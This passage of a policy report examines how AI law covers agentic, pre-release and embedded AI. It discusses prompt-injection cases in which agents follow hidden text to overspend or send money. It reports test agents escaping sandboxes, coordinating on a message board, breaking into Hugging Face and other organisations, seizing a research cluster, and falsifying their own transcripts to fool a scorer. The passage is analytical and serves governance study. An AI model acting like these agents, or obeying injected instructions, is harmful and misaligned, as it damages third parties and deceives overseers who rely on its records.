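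Tilia is the provider of an AI system. Buying supplies isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the requirements for logs, human supervision and resistance to errors don't apply, provided that Tilia's documents limit the agent to purchasing. The bakery is a deployer, but its duty to have a competent person supervise the agent would also apply only if the use were high-risk. The toolmaker has no role under the Act. The platform probably has none either if it only runs the agent and makes payments. If it sold the agent under its own name, it would be in much the same position as Tilia.

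| Party | What it could have done | AI Act duty to prevent this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer | Train Heron to ignore commands in web pages | None specific, since the loss isn't systemic |
| Tilia, the agent's builder | Require approval for unusual orders | None, since purchasing isn't a high-risk use |
| The toolmaker | Remove hidden text from results | None, since it has no role in the Act |
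| The platform | Refuse payments above a limit | Probably none |
| The bakery | Check the order | None |

Five parties could have prevented the loss, and the AI Act required none of them to. Under other law, the bakery can rely on its contracts with Tilia and the platform, though these may exclude such losses. It can also dispute the card payment, which the card issuer may regard as authorised, or pursue whoever wrote the hidden text, who may be impossible to find. Product liability law is of little use for a bad purchase because it mostly compensates people for injuries and damaged property.

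If the buyer were a consumer, the law would be even less clear. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, by the law professor Christoph Busch, points out that EU law requires consumers to acknowledge explicitly that they are about to owe money. Nobody has settled whether an agent can do that for them. Existing rules also give little guidance on how to divide a loss between the consumer, the agent's provider and the trader. The rules against manipulative website design protect consumers but not the agents that shop for them.

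If the bakery started using Tilia's agent to shortlist job applicants, the Act would class that as a high-risk use. By changing the agent's purpose in this way, the bakery would itself become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties once they take effect. Under an amendment in this year's AI Omnibus, Tilia would have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not adapt the agent for such uses. The Act therefore adds duties when the bakery gives the agent this new purpose, but not when it raises the agent's spending limit from €500 to €50,000.

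A law about AI can reasonably leave the loss of €18,000 worth of flour to contracts and courts. The case for a duty to prevent such losses is stronger if the same trick works on thousands of agents at once, which is quite possible because nearly all the prominent agents run on three families of models. In that case, training Heron better would protect more people than any change at Tilia, which is a reason to place duties on the model's developer.

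### What an agent platform can control

A platform that required approval for unusual payments would have stopped the bakery's order, whatever had gone wrong inside Heron. Platforms are attractive as a control point mainly because they sit between an agent's decision and its effect, and can act on the effect without understanding the decision. They have four main ways to do so.

One is identity. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, advises giving each agent its own identity and credentials that the company can revoke, instead of letting it log in as a member of staff. Many organisations don't do this yet. The guide cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% couldn't clearly distinguish what their agents had done from what people had done. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes proposals to extend the common standards for logging in to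 websites so that they also record which agent is acting and for whom.

Platforms can also limit agents' permissions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which determines what data an agent can read, from action control, which applies when it tries to act. Ordinary company software has plenty of access control, but an agent also needs action control, because it may read a price list safely and then misuse an order form. Some large vendors are adding such controls. Salesforce, for example, has connected Slack, its workplace chat program, to software called OpenShell, so that a team can approve or reject an agent's request for more permissions.

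Control over payments is a special case of this, and the easiest to enforce, because banks already apply numerical spending limits. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent asks for approval at checkout, while Perplexity's browser agent Comet continues on its own once the user starts it.

Finally, a platform can keep logs. Logs don't prevent anything directly, but without them the bakery couldn't show whether the fault lay with its own instructions, the model, the tool or the catalogue. The same problem occurs within companies. According to *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), one team often owns the model, another the computers and a third the policy, so nobody can reconstruct who authorised an action.

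Attackers can avoid these controls by running their own agents, so platforms do little against the catastrophic misuse that frontier laws were written to prevent. Even with an ordinary customer, a platform may see an order for 900 sacks without knowing that the bakery wanted 20. If the platform asks for approval too often, users will start to click "yes" without reading. A small business may also object to identity checks that reveal its legal identity to every website its agent visits.

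### What the companies disclose

A regulator who wanted to rely on these controls would first need to know which agents have them, and that is hard to find out. The latest edition of the AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, looked for eight facts about the safety of each of 30 agents, such as whether anyone outside the company had tested it. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. The share missing was highest for business platforms, at 66%, and lowest for chat assistants, at 44%.

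Developers publish more about models than about agents. Only four of the 30 agents had their own safety reports, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Developers published performance results for nine. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer said that many companies "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying language model, and disclose little or nothing about the safety of the agents built on it. The American frontier laws won't do much to change this, because the release reports they require are about models.

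Outsiders often can't tell that they are dealing with an agent. The researchers found no sign that 21 of the 30 agents disclose by default that they are AI. Seven publish stable technical details that let websites recognise them, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets websites verify where they came from. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) notes that this ambiguity makes it harder for shops to detect fraud and establish who was responsible when something goes wrong.

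Records of the agents' activity were also patchy. Ten agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or notified users only when they reached a limit.

These figures may make the companies look worse than they are. The index describes products as they were at the end of 2025, and they change every few weeks. The researchers read public documents and tried some of the products, but they didn't test whether any safeguard worked. They asked every company for corrections, and only four gave substantive replies. A missing entry means they found nothing public, and a business platform may well share its test results privately with customers. But a regulator or a small customer without a private contract has to rely on the same public documents.

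### New rules for agents, or better use of the old ones

The European Commission doesn't think it needs new rules. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The issue arose after several companies' models broke out of tests and reached other organisations' systems. The Commission added that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of training until they retire the model. Since August, the AI Office has been able to ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market.

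This is a good answer about providers of advanced models, though lawyers disagree on whether the powers cover a model that isn't yet on the market. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also thinks the legal powers exist, but says the AI Office lacks the resources and political backing to use them. However, the Commission's statement concerned models, and the gaps in the bakery's case lay with the builder, the toolmaker and the platform.

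Gardhouse and Oueslati don't ask for a new law either, at least at first. They want the technical standards for high-risk systems to address agents explicitly, and they want the AI Office to clarify what it expects of model providers. For example, it could explain which uses in agents a provider has to foresee, and whether the provider is responsible for harm that arises only when several agents interact. Such guidance is much faster than legislation, but it can't create a duty for a toolmaker that the Act leaves out.

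Singapore has gone further by writing a framework specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which it released at Davos on 22 January 2026. Raji and Bashir (2026) knew of no other formal framework for agents when they wrote *Towards Agentic AI Governance*. The framework describes agentic AI as "systems that can plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives" and acknowledges that experts don't agree on what an agent is. Its definition depends on what a system does, so it covers Tilia's agent however much computing went into Heron. But the definition's boundary is blurred, because many ordinary programs now plan a few steps ahead. That matters less in guidance like Singapore's than it would in a law with fines.

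The American work is at an earlier stage. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, but as of June the standards were still being written, according to *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*. Private certification has moved faster. Under the AIUC-1 standard, auditors check that a company prevents unauthorised actions by its agents, though the standard doesn't specify how. In Britain, the data protection regulator has issued a call for evidence, which comes before any decision on rules.

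The criteria that *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses to compare countries suggest what a fuller set of rules would contain. They include whether official documents restrict an agent's permissions and use of tools, whether those documents require human authorisation for risky operations, and whether an authority has investigated or warned about particular products. A government could meet all of these criteria without knowing how much computing power anyone used to train a model.

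In China, much of the interest is in identity. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a national system in which a person proves who they are once and then links each new agent to that verified identity. Helper agents that share the first agent's connection to its tools inherit the link. The aim is to make agents traceable to their owners without showing the owner's legal identity to every website. This would help a seller who gets a strange order from an unknown agent, but it would have done little for the bakery, since everyone already knew whose agent had ordered the flour.

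## Models used inside the laboratory before release

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI was running them on its own computers and never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. A rule that applies only once outsiders have access to a model would never have covered that one.

### The Hugging Face breach

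OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May. Most agents were supposed to work alone, each in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). On 12 May, one of them left a note for the others in a shared system, which agents gradually turned into a message board. Within two weeks, an agent had also reached the internet without OpenAI's permission.

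A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to the message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared system. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed. The people in charge of the repair didn't know what the agents had used the system for.

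By 8 July the agents had a new board. In their test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat. On 11 and 12 July they broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but carried on. Between 13 and 19 July, agents went back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

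Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and its staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. A developer is normally the only party that can see internal use, but in this case the victim saw it before the developer did.

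### What METR could and couldn't check

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share took part.

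The accounts differ most on motive. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on 21 July, that the models had broken into another company to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject those answers. In August, OpenAI largely agreed, and added that its scorer made no such check, so the agents had no need to break in.

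This matters to regulators because the agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found that they succeeded, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, had told Fortune (2026) in July that the incident showed no sign of models trying to mislead their users. That may still be right, since the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, but an inspector would have to rely on the same transcripts.

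OpenAI chose the dates of METR's work, 26 June to 13 July, and the seven questions it covered. Those questions left out the events in training and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. METR could not query the main model because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says it disclosed every important removal. METR accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

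Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong post about the report, objected that an investigation on these terms wasn't independent. One wanted a law requiring outside investigations of severe incidents. Investigators would then no longer need permission, but they would still have a large volume of material to analyze. METR had so much to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents it describes as often unreliable. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July.

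### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. In one case Claude reached several hundred rows of a real company's database. In another it published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

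Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, and the open connection supports that view. But the evidence on the models is mixed. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while the older Opus 4.7 kept attacking a system it had recognised as real.

In May, also during a test that Irregular ran, Google's Gemini broke into three companies and stopped after it identified them as real (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Irregular says it notified the laboratories concerned in late July. Google publicly confirmed the incidents on 18 September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them.

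The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. Unlike Hugging Face, they would probably never have found out if Anthropic had not looked and told them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

### Whether the AI Act applied

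The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models applies once a developer places a model on the EU market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, points out that "placing on the market" is a concept from product law. It suits products like toasters, which can hardly hurt anyone outside the factory before they leave it, but an AI agent with a network connection can hurt people outside the laboratory before it is released.

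For most products, the Act's exclusion for research and testing ends at launch. OpenAI never planned to launch its research model, so on a literal reading the exclusion would have applied indefinitely. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the escape involving Hugging Face's servers fits that category poorly, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose.

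The Commission holds that the duties apply from the start of training until the model is retired. This works for a model that is going to be released, but it doesn't obviously work for one that never will be.

A better argument starts from the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, two days before the break-in, and Sol agents copied some of Hugging Face's private data. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, argues that this was enough to bring the incident under the Act. It notes that a reportable incident can be an indirect result of a model's actions, and that a useful report on Sol would also have to describe the research model's part. This reading is sensible, but it works only because OpenAI happened to be testing Sol as well as the research model that week.

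For Anthropic, the answer may differ by model. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both reached customers, so for them the exclusion depends on whether each test came before or after release. Anthropic's internal research model is in the same position as OpenAI's.

### A definition written for systems

Even if the Act covers a model, the developer has to report only "serious incidents". The Act defines these as events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI explains that lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and didn't adapt it when they added the chapter on models.

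The Hugging Face breach fits it poorly. Nobody died, and Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law. Harm to property is the closest match, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

The Commission has tried to fix this through guidelines, which add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. The code of practice that OpenAI signed does the same, though neither document binds a court. The guidelines mention a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, so they evidently cover some cases in which the model is the attacker.

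OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It did not report an earlier incident in May, when its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. Soares says the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident. LawAI thinks OpenAI may have failed to report it partly because the law is unclear. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. When the duty to report is vague, a developer can report an incident that is already in the news and leave out others.

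### Investigations and a lawsuit

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information in October, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). In its first requests to developers of advanced models, the Commission asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't escape. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubt over whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and some lawyers argue that the research exclusion exempts them.

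Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Under this theory, the incidents wouldn't have to meet the definition of a serious incident, because the duty to assess risk doesn't depend on one. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but it has had that power only since 2 August, after all of these incidents. The duties had already applied for a year by then, so the companies may well contest how far back fines can apply.

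The American cases rest on older law. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Those are the terms of a negligence claim, which a court could decide without ruling on whether OpenAI had deployed the model. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection inquiry. CBS News reported in October that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Consumer law is a poor fit for a test that involved no consumers, but it may apply if a company misled customers about how carefully it works.

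### The warnings of 2025

METR described this gap in January 2025, a year and a half before the breach. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, it argued that a developer could endanger the public by possessing, testing or internally using a powerful model, so checks just before release would come too late. That April, Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They worried mostly that companies would use unreleased models to speed up their own research without governments knowing.

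California's SB 53, signed that September, addressed part of this through safety frameworks and regular summaries of the risks from internal use. LawAI points out that the summaries contain only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a developer that assesses these risks less thoroughly will have less to report.

The law's duty to report incidents was even less useful in July. Nobody was hurt, so the only category that could apply was dangerous deception of the developer. The falsified transcripts might qualify, but OpenAI could argue that they concerned the scoring of a test. It also isn't publicly known whether the research model exceeded the law's compute threshold.

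Governor Newsom's administration has since started to revise the definition through executive order N-9-26, which directs state agencies to recommend amendments that would cover losses of control like this one. LawAI wants developers to report whenever one of their models carries out an autonomous cyberattack or gets around its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. It would also apply this duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training.

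A rule on "internal use" can miss these incidents too. Under Kwon and Casper's definition, a model that is only being tested isn't yet in internal use, and the misbehaviour had started even earlier, during training in May. A duty that begins when staff start using a model for their work would have taken effect after both the training and the test.

### Whether general law is enough

Hacking is already illegal without an AI statute. Supporters of general law can also argue that it applies to every form of deployment, so it can't become outdated the way a rule about release can. California's lawsuit shows that a state can sue under general law within months.

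Computer misuse law is hard to apply here because it generally punishes people who intend to break in, and no employee at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. LawAI sees a plausible case under the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but says courts would first have to settle difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility. LawAI wants prosecutors to test the case, and Congress to extend the law to developers whose recklessness lets an agent break in.

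Negligence doesn't require intent, and the warnings of May and June would help a claimant show that OpenAI should have acted sooner. But someone has to sue, and a small company hacked by a developer may prefer the developer's help to years in court. Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave the company special access to its models for defence. Product liability claims face a different obstacle because, as Gori notes, a manufacturer can argue under the EU's directive that it lost control of the product against its will.

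Data protection law comes closest to imposing a duty to report. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that learns of a breach of personal data must usually notify the regulator within 72 hours. But the duty falls mainly on whoever holds the data, which here means the victim. The organisations that Anthropic's models entered didn't know it had happened, so they couldn't have reported it.

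The differences are clearest when each law is applied to single events:

| Event in 2026 | AI Act incident report | SB 53 incident report | General law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents communicate without permission during training, May | Probably not required | Probably not required | No outside victim |
| Agents flood RubyGems, May | Required, according to the Commission | Probably not required | Arguable |
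| Agents break into Hugging Face, July | Required on the Commission's reading, through Sol | Only if the deception category applies | Arguable; California has sued |
| Agents take over an OpenAI cluster, July | Arguable, if a marketed model took part | Only if the deception category applies | No outside victim |

General law is weakest on the first and last events. OpenAI's agents could take over OpenAI's own computers without giving any outsider a reason to sue, although many safety researchers fear a model that can seize control of its developer's research systems. The events in May were also the best opportunity to prevent those in July. A court can later punish a company for ignoring such a warning, but only if someone finds out about it.

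So the strongest case for a special rule on unreleased models is for a reporting requirement, and general law can address most other concerns. But under a broad requirement, a company that runs tens of thousands of agents could overwhelm a state office with reports of trivial near misses, and one that fears punishment might avoid looking for problems. LawAI would combine the reporting requirement with a duty to maintain reasonable means of detecting problems. For the EU, it also suggests borrowing from aviation, where people who report a mistake can get protection from sanctions.

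## AI built into devices, vehicles and operating systems

Embedded AI is much easier for a regulator to find than a model inside a laboratory, because someone sells it or drives it on public roads. Regulators also had powers over cars and toys long before either contained a language model. Some embedded AI is therefore subject to stricter law than any chatbot, even though rules for frontier models mostly don't cover embedded AI, as their critics say.

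The rules for a product with embedded AI usually bind its manufacturer or operator, regardless of who trained the model. The rules also have to account for products that change after they are sold. A software update can change how a car drives, and the regulator may have examined only the old version.

Embedded AI comes in three kinds. Some models run entirely on a phone or computer. Some assistants come with an operating system but run mostly on remote servers. Other systems, such as driverless cars and robots, act in the physical world.

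### Models that run on the device

Suppose Heron's developer trains a small version of the model for phones, Heron Mini, with 4 billion parameters. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 2 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data, so training on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 4 billion × 20 trillion, or 4.8 × 10^23, operations. The EU's upper tier starts at about 20 times that much compute, and the American frontier laws start at about 200 times.

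The developer would still have to complete the EU's basic paperwork for general-purpose models, and the Commission could move Heron Mini to the upper tier if it were unusually capable. The American laws have no similar provision for capable small models.

This gap is probably less dangerous than it looks. The 4-billion-parameter model matched larger ones by combining many of its own answers, which would be slow on a phone and drain the battery. Someone planning a serious attack would do better to run a bigger open-weight model on rented processors.

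The phone's maker can usually replace Heron Mini in a system update for as long as it supports the phone. That power could matter more if models start to learn from their users. Goemans and colleagues describe how a safe model that keeps learning could gradually become unsafe, by accident or because someone feeds it bad data. Two phones that left the factory with the same model would then contain different ones, and testing one would provide less evidence about the other. Most current models don't change this way, partly because learning a new task often makes them worse at old ones.

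### How California took Waymo off its freeways

On 5 November 2026, three driverless taxis from Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)).

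The DMV could act within days because Waymo needs its permission to drive at all. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) explains that the department restricted two permits, one for deployment and one for driverless testing. A company needs these permits to run cars on public roads without a human driver, however much computing it used to train its software. Because testing needs a permit too, Waymo couldn't avoid the order by calling its freeway trips research. Some lawyers say AI laboratories can use that label to avoid obligations under the EU's AI Act.

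The order was also narrower than the Commerce Department's letter in June, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone. Waymo kept driving on California's city streets, and it can return to the freeways once it shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. The company chose to go further than the order required and stopped freeway rides in every market, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

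*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo says that none involved a collision or an injury. California acts on near misses by cars, but it may never learn of near misses at AI laboratories because its frontier AI law generally counts a loss of control only if someone is injured.

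### Two recalls and the limits of updates

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, also regulates Waymo. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, and when the defect is in software, the car doesn't need to go to a garage.

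One Waymo recall concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company had finished updating its cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the notice. The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November and kept its cars off freeways in the meantime.

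Waymo can update its cars quickly because it owns them and controls their software. A manufacturer that has sold a million cars has to persuade owners to install an update, and the maker of a toy that never connects to the internet may have to recall it.

A quick update doesn't necessarily work, however. Waymo cars had driven into construction zones on 18 May too, and in June the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars to prevent further incidents. The DMV told KQED that the November incidents came after those earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). NHTSA is also looking into a late 2025 update that was supposed to make Waymo's cars wait behind stopped school buses. The cars committed most of the known violations after Waymo announced the fix was in place. A regulator that can order a software change also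 needs a way to test the new version, and neither recall provides one by itself.

### What 271 million miles can and can't show

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. At those rates, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes over the whole distance, and human drivers would have had about 1,023. Waymo also reports a 95% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death.

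The company did this analysis itself, using crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Some of its choices still affect the result. For example, it raised its estimate of the human crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The adjustment is reasonable, and without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be large, at about 74%.

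The best outside check on Waymo's safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate crash reports and decided which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than people.

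Even IIHS relied on Waymo's own mileage figures. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo's competitors don't volunteer theirs, so nobody can work out how often their cars crash per mile. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Requiring companies to report mileage would fix much of this at little cost.

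None of these figures shows whether the DMV was right about freeways. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, and crash statistics wouldn't include the closed-lane incidents because none of them involved a crash. Waymo's cars may well be safer than human drivers on city streets and still be a danger to a road crew working in a closed lane.

### Talking toys

On 24 November 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced that she had signed a five-year ban on toys with built-in AI chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026) reports that the ban covers manufacturing, distribution and sale, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. It takes effect on 22 February 2027, so shops can still sell the toys at Christmas 2026. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Hochul said some of the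 toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" and talking explicitly.

The ban is meant to give experts time to study the toys. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* describes a task force of several state agencies that will carry out the study. The bill as first introduced called for a study of, among other things, the toys' security against data breaches and whether they push children to buy subscriptions or virtual currency. But under a ban, the task force will have few toys in New York homes to study and will have to rely on tests or evidence from other places.

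GeekRadar's *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026) explains that whether the ban covers a toy depends on the age group the toy is for and the kind of relationship its software is meant to maintain with the child. The size of the toy's model doesn't matter. The ban isn't aimed at a bear that plays a recorded story when someone squeezes its paw. The official description, quoted in TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026), gives examples that "use the internet to hold conversations with kids". A bear with Heron Mini inside wouldn't need the internet, but the description also mentions "embedded" chatbots, which suggests that the ban covers such a bear too. A manufacturer might dispute that.

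A tablet app with a cartoon bear can hold the same conversation as a chatbot toy without being a toy in the usual sense. Other laws partly address this gap. New York restricted unsafe chatbot features for minors in October, and *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes limits on chatbot sessions in the laws that California passed in September. These laws regulate the conversation whether or not it happens through a toy, which the toy ban does not. Children need both kinds of protection if companies can quickly move a chatbot from a toy to an app.

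Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reported in June that California's Senate had passed a similar bill, a member of Congress had introduced a federal one, and a Maryland bill had died. More than 155 child safety advocates and experts also asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys, which would restrict sales in every state at once through online shops rather than laws.

### Europe's route through product safety

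The EU requires manufacturers to show that many physical products are safe before selling them. The AI Act adds AI to these checks. It treats AI that is a "safety component" of a product as high-risk, and the European Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

AI becomes high-risk by this route if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU safety laws that the Act lists, or is itself such a product, and that law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. The manufacturer then has to show, usually as part of the same check, that the AI is accurate, keeps logs and allows human supervision. The same requirements apply whether the model took 10^22 or 10^26 operations to train, and whether it runs in the product or on a server.

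This works well for a surgical robot, where a mistake causes an injury and inspectors already know how to look for it. It works much less well for a talking toy bear, because the danger is in what the bear tells a child, which may not count as a failure of a safety component. Toymakers can also often certify their own products without an outside check. Cars mostly follow a separate approval system, so the high-risk duties wouldn't apply directly to a Waymo car in Europe.

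Manufacturers were due to start meeting these duties in August 2027, but this year's amending law postponed them to August 2028. Until then, surgical robots are still covered by the law on medical devices. The AI Act's ban on harmful AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, has applied since February 2025 and could cover a toy that manipulates children. The delay therefore mostly affects checks specific to AI, such as whether the manufacturer tested the model on suitable data. This still matters to a hospital choosing a surgical robot in 2027, but much less than it would if no other law applied.

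### An assistant with access to everything

The largest gap concerns AI assistants built into phones, which millions of people already own. Suppose a phone company builds hosted Heron into its operating system as an assistant that can read messages, photos and the calendar, see the screen, and press buttons in other apps. The assistant receives a message with hidden instructions, follows them, and uses the owner's banking app to send money to a stranger.

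A financial regulator supervises the bank, but when an assistant makes a payment on a customer's phone, the bank sees only a payment from that phone. A health regulator supervises certain medical apps, but not an assistant that reads their screens. A data protection authority can examine whether the phone company handles personal information lawfully, and a consumer agency can act if the company misled buyers about safety. Unlike the DMV, which decides where Waymo may drive, none of these agencies decides in advance what a general assistant may do on a phone.

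The EU's product-safety route doesn't cover an ordinary phone assistant, because it isn't a safety component, and moving a customer's money isn't one of the AI Act's high-risk uses either. Frontier laws apply to Heron's developer, which can train the model to ignore hidden instructions, but the phone company decides what the assistant may open. Phones normally stop apps from reading each other's data, and an assistant that can read the whole screen gets around this.

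If the assistant ran on the phone itself, the model would not even have an outside host. Microsoft's Recall, announced in 2024, similarly ran on the user's own computer, where it saved pictures of the screen every few seconds for the user to search later. Security researchers objected, Britain's data protection regulator asked Microsoft for an explanation, and Microsoft delayed the feature and made it optional. Public pressure and privacy law did some good without any AI statute. But Recall only recorded what people did, and privacy law applies less to an assistant that acts for them.

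Advocates have campaigned on embedded AI mainly where children use it. Most objections to assistants have come from privacy and security specialists, and have concerned the data an assistant collects more than its power to act. A campaign over assistants would be harder to run than the one over toys, since many customers want an assistant that can access all their apps.

### Would rules for models have prevented any of this?

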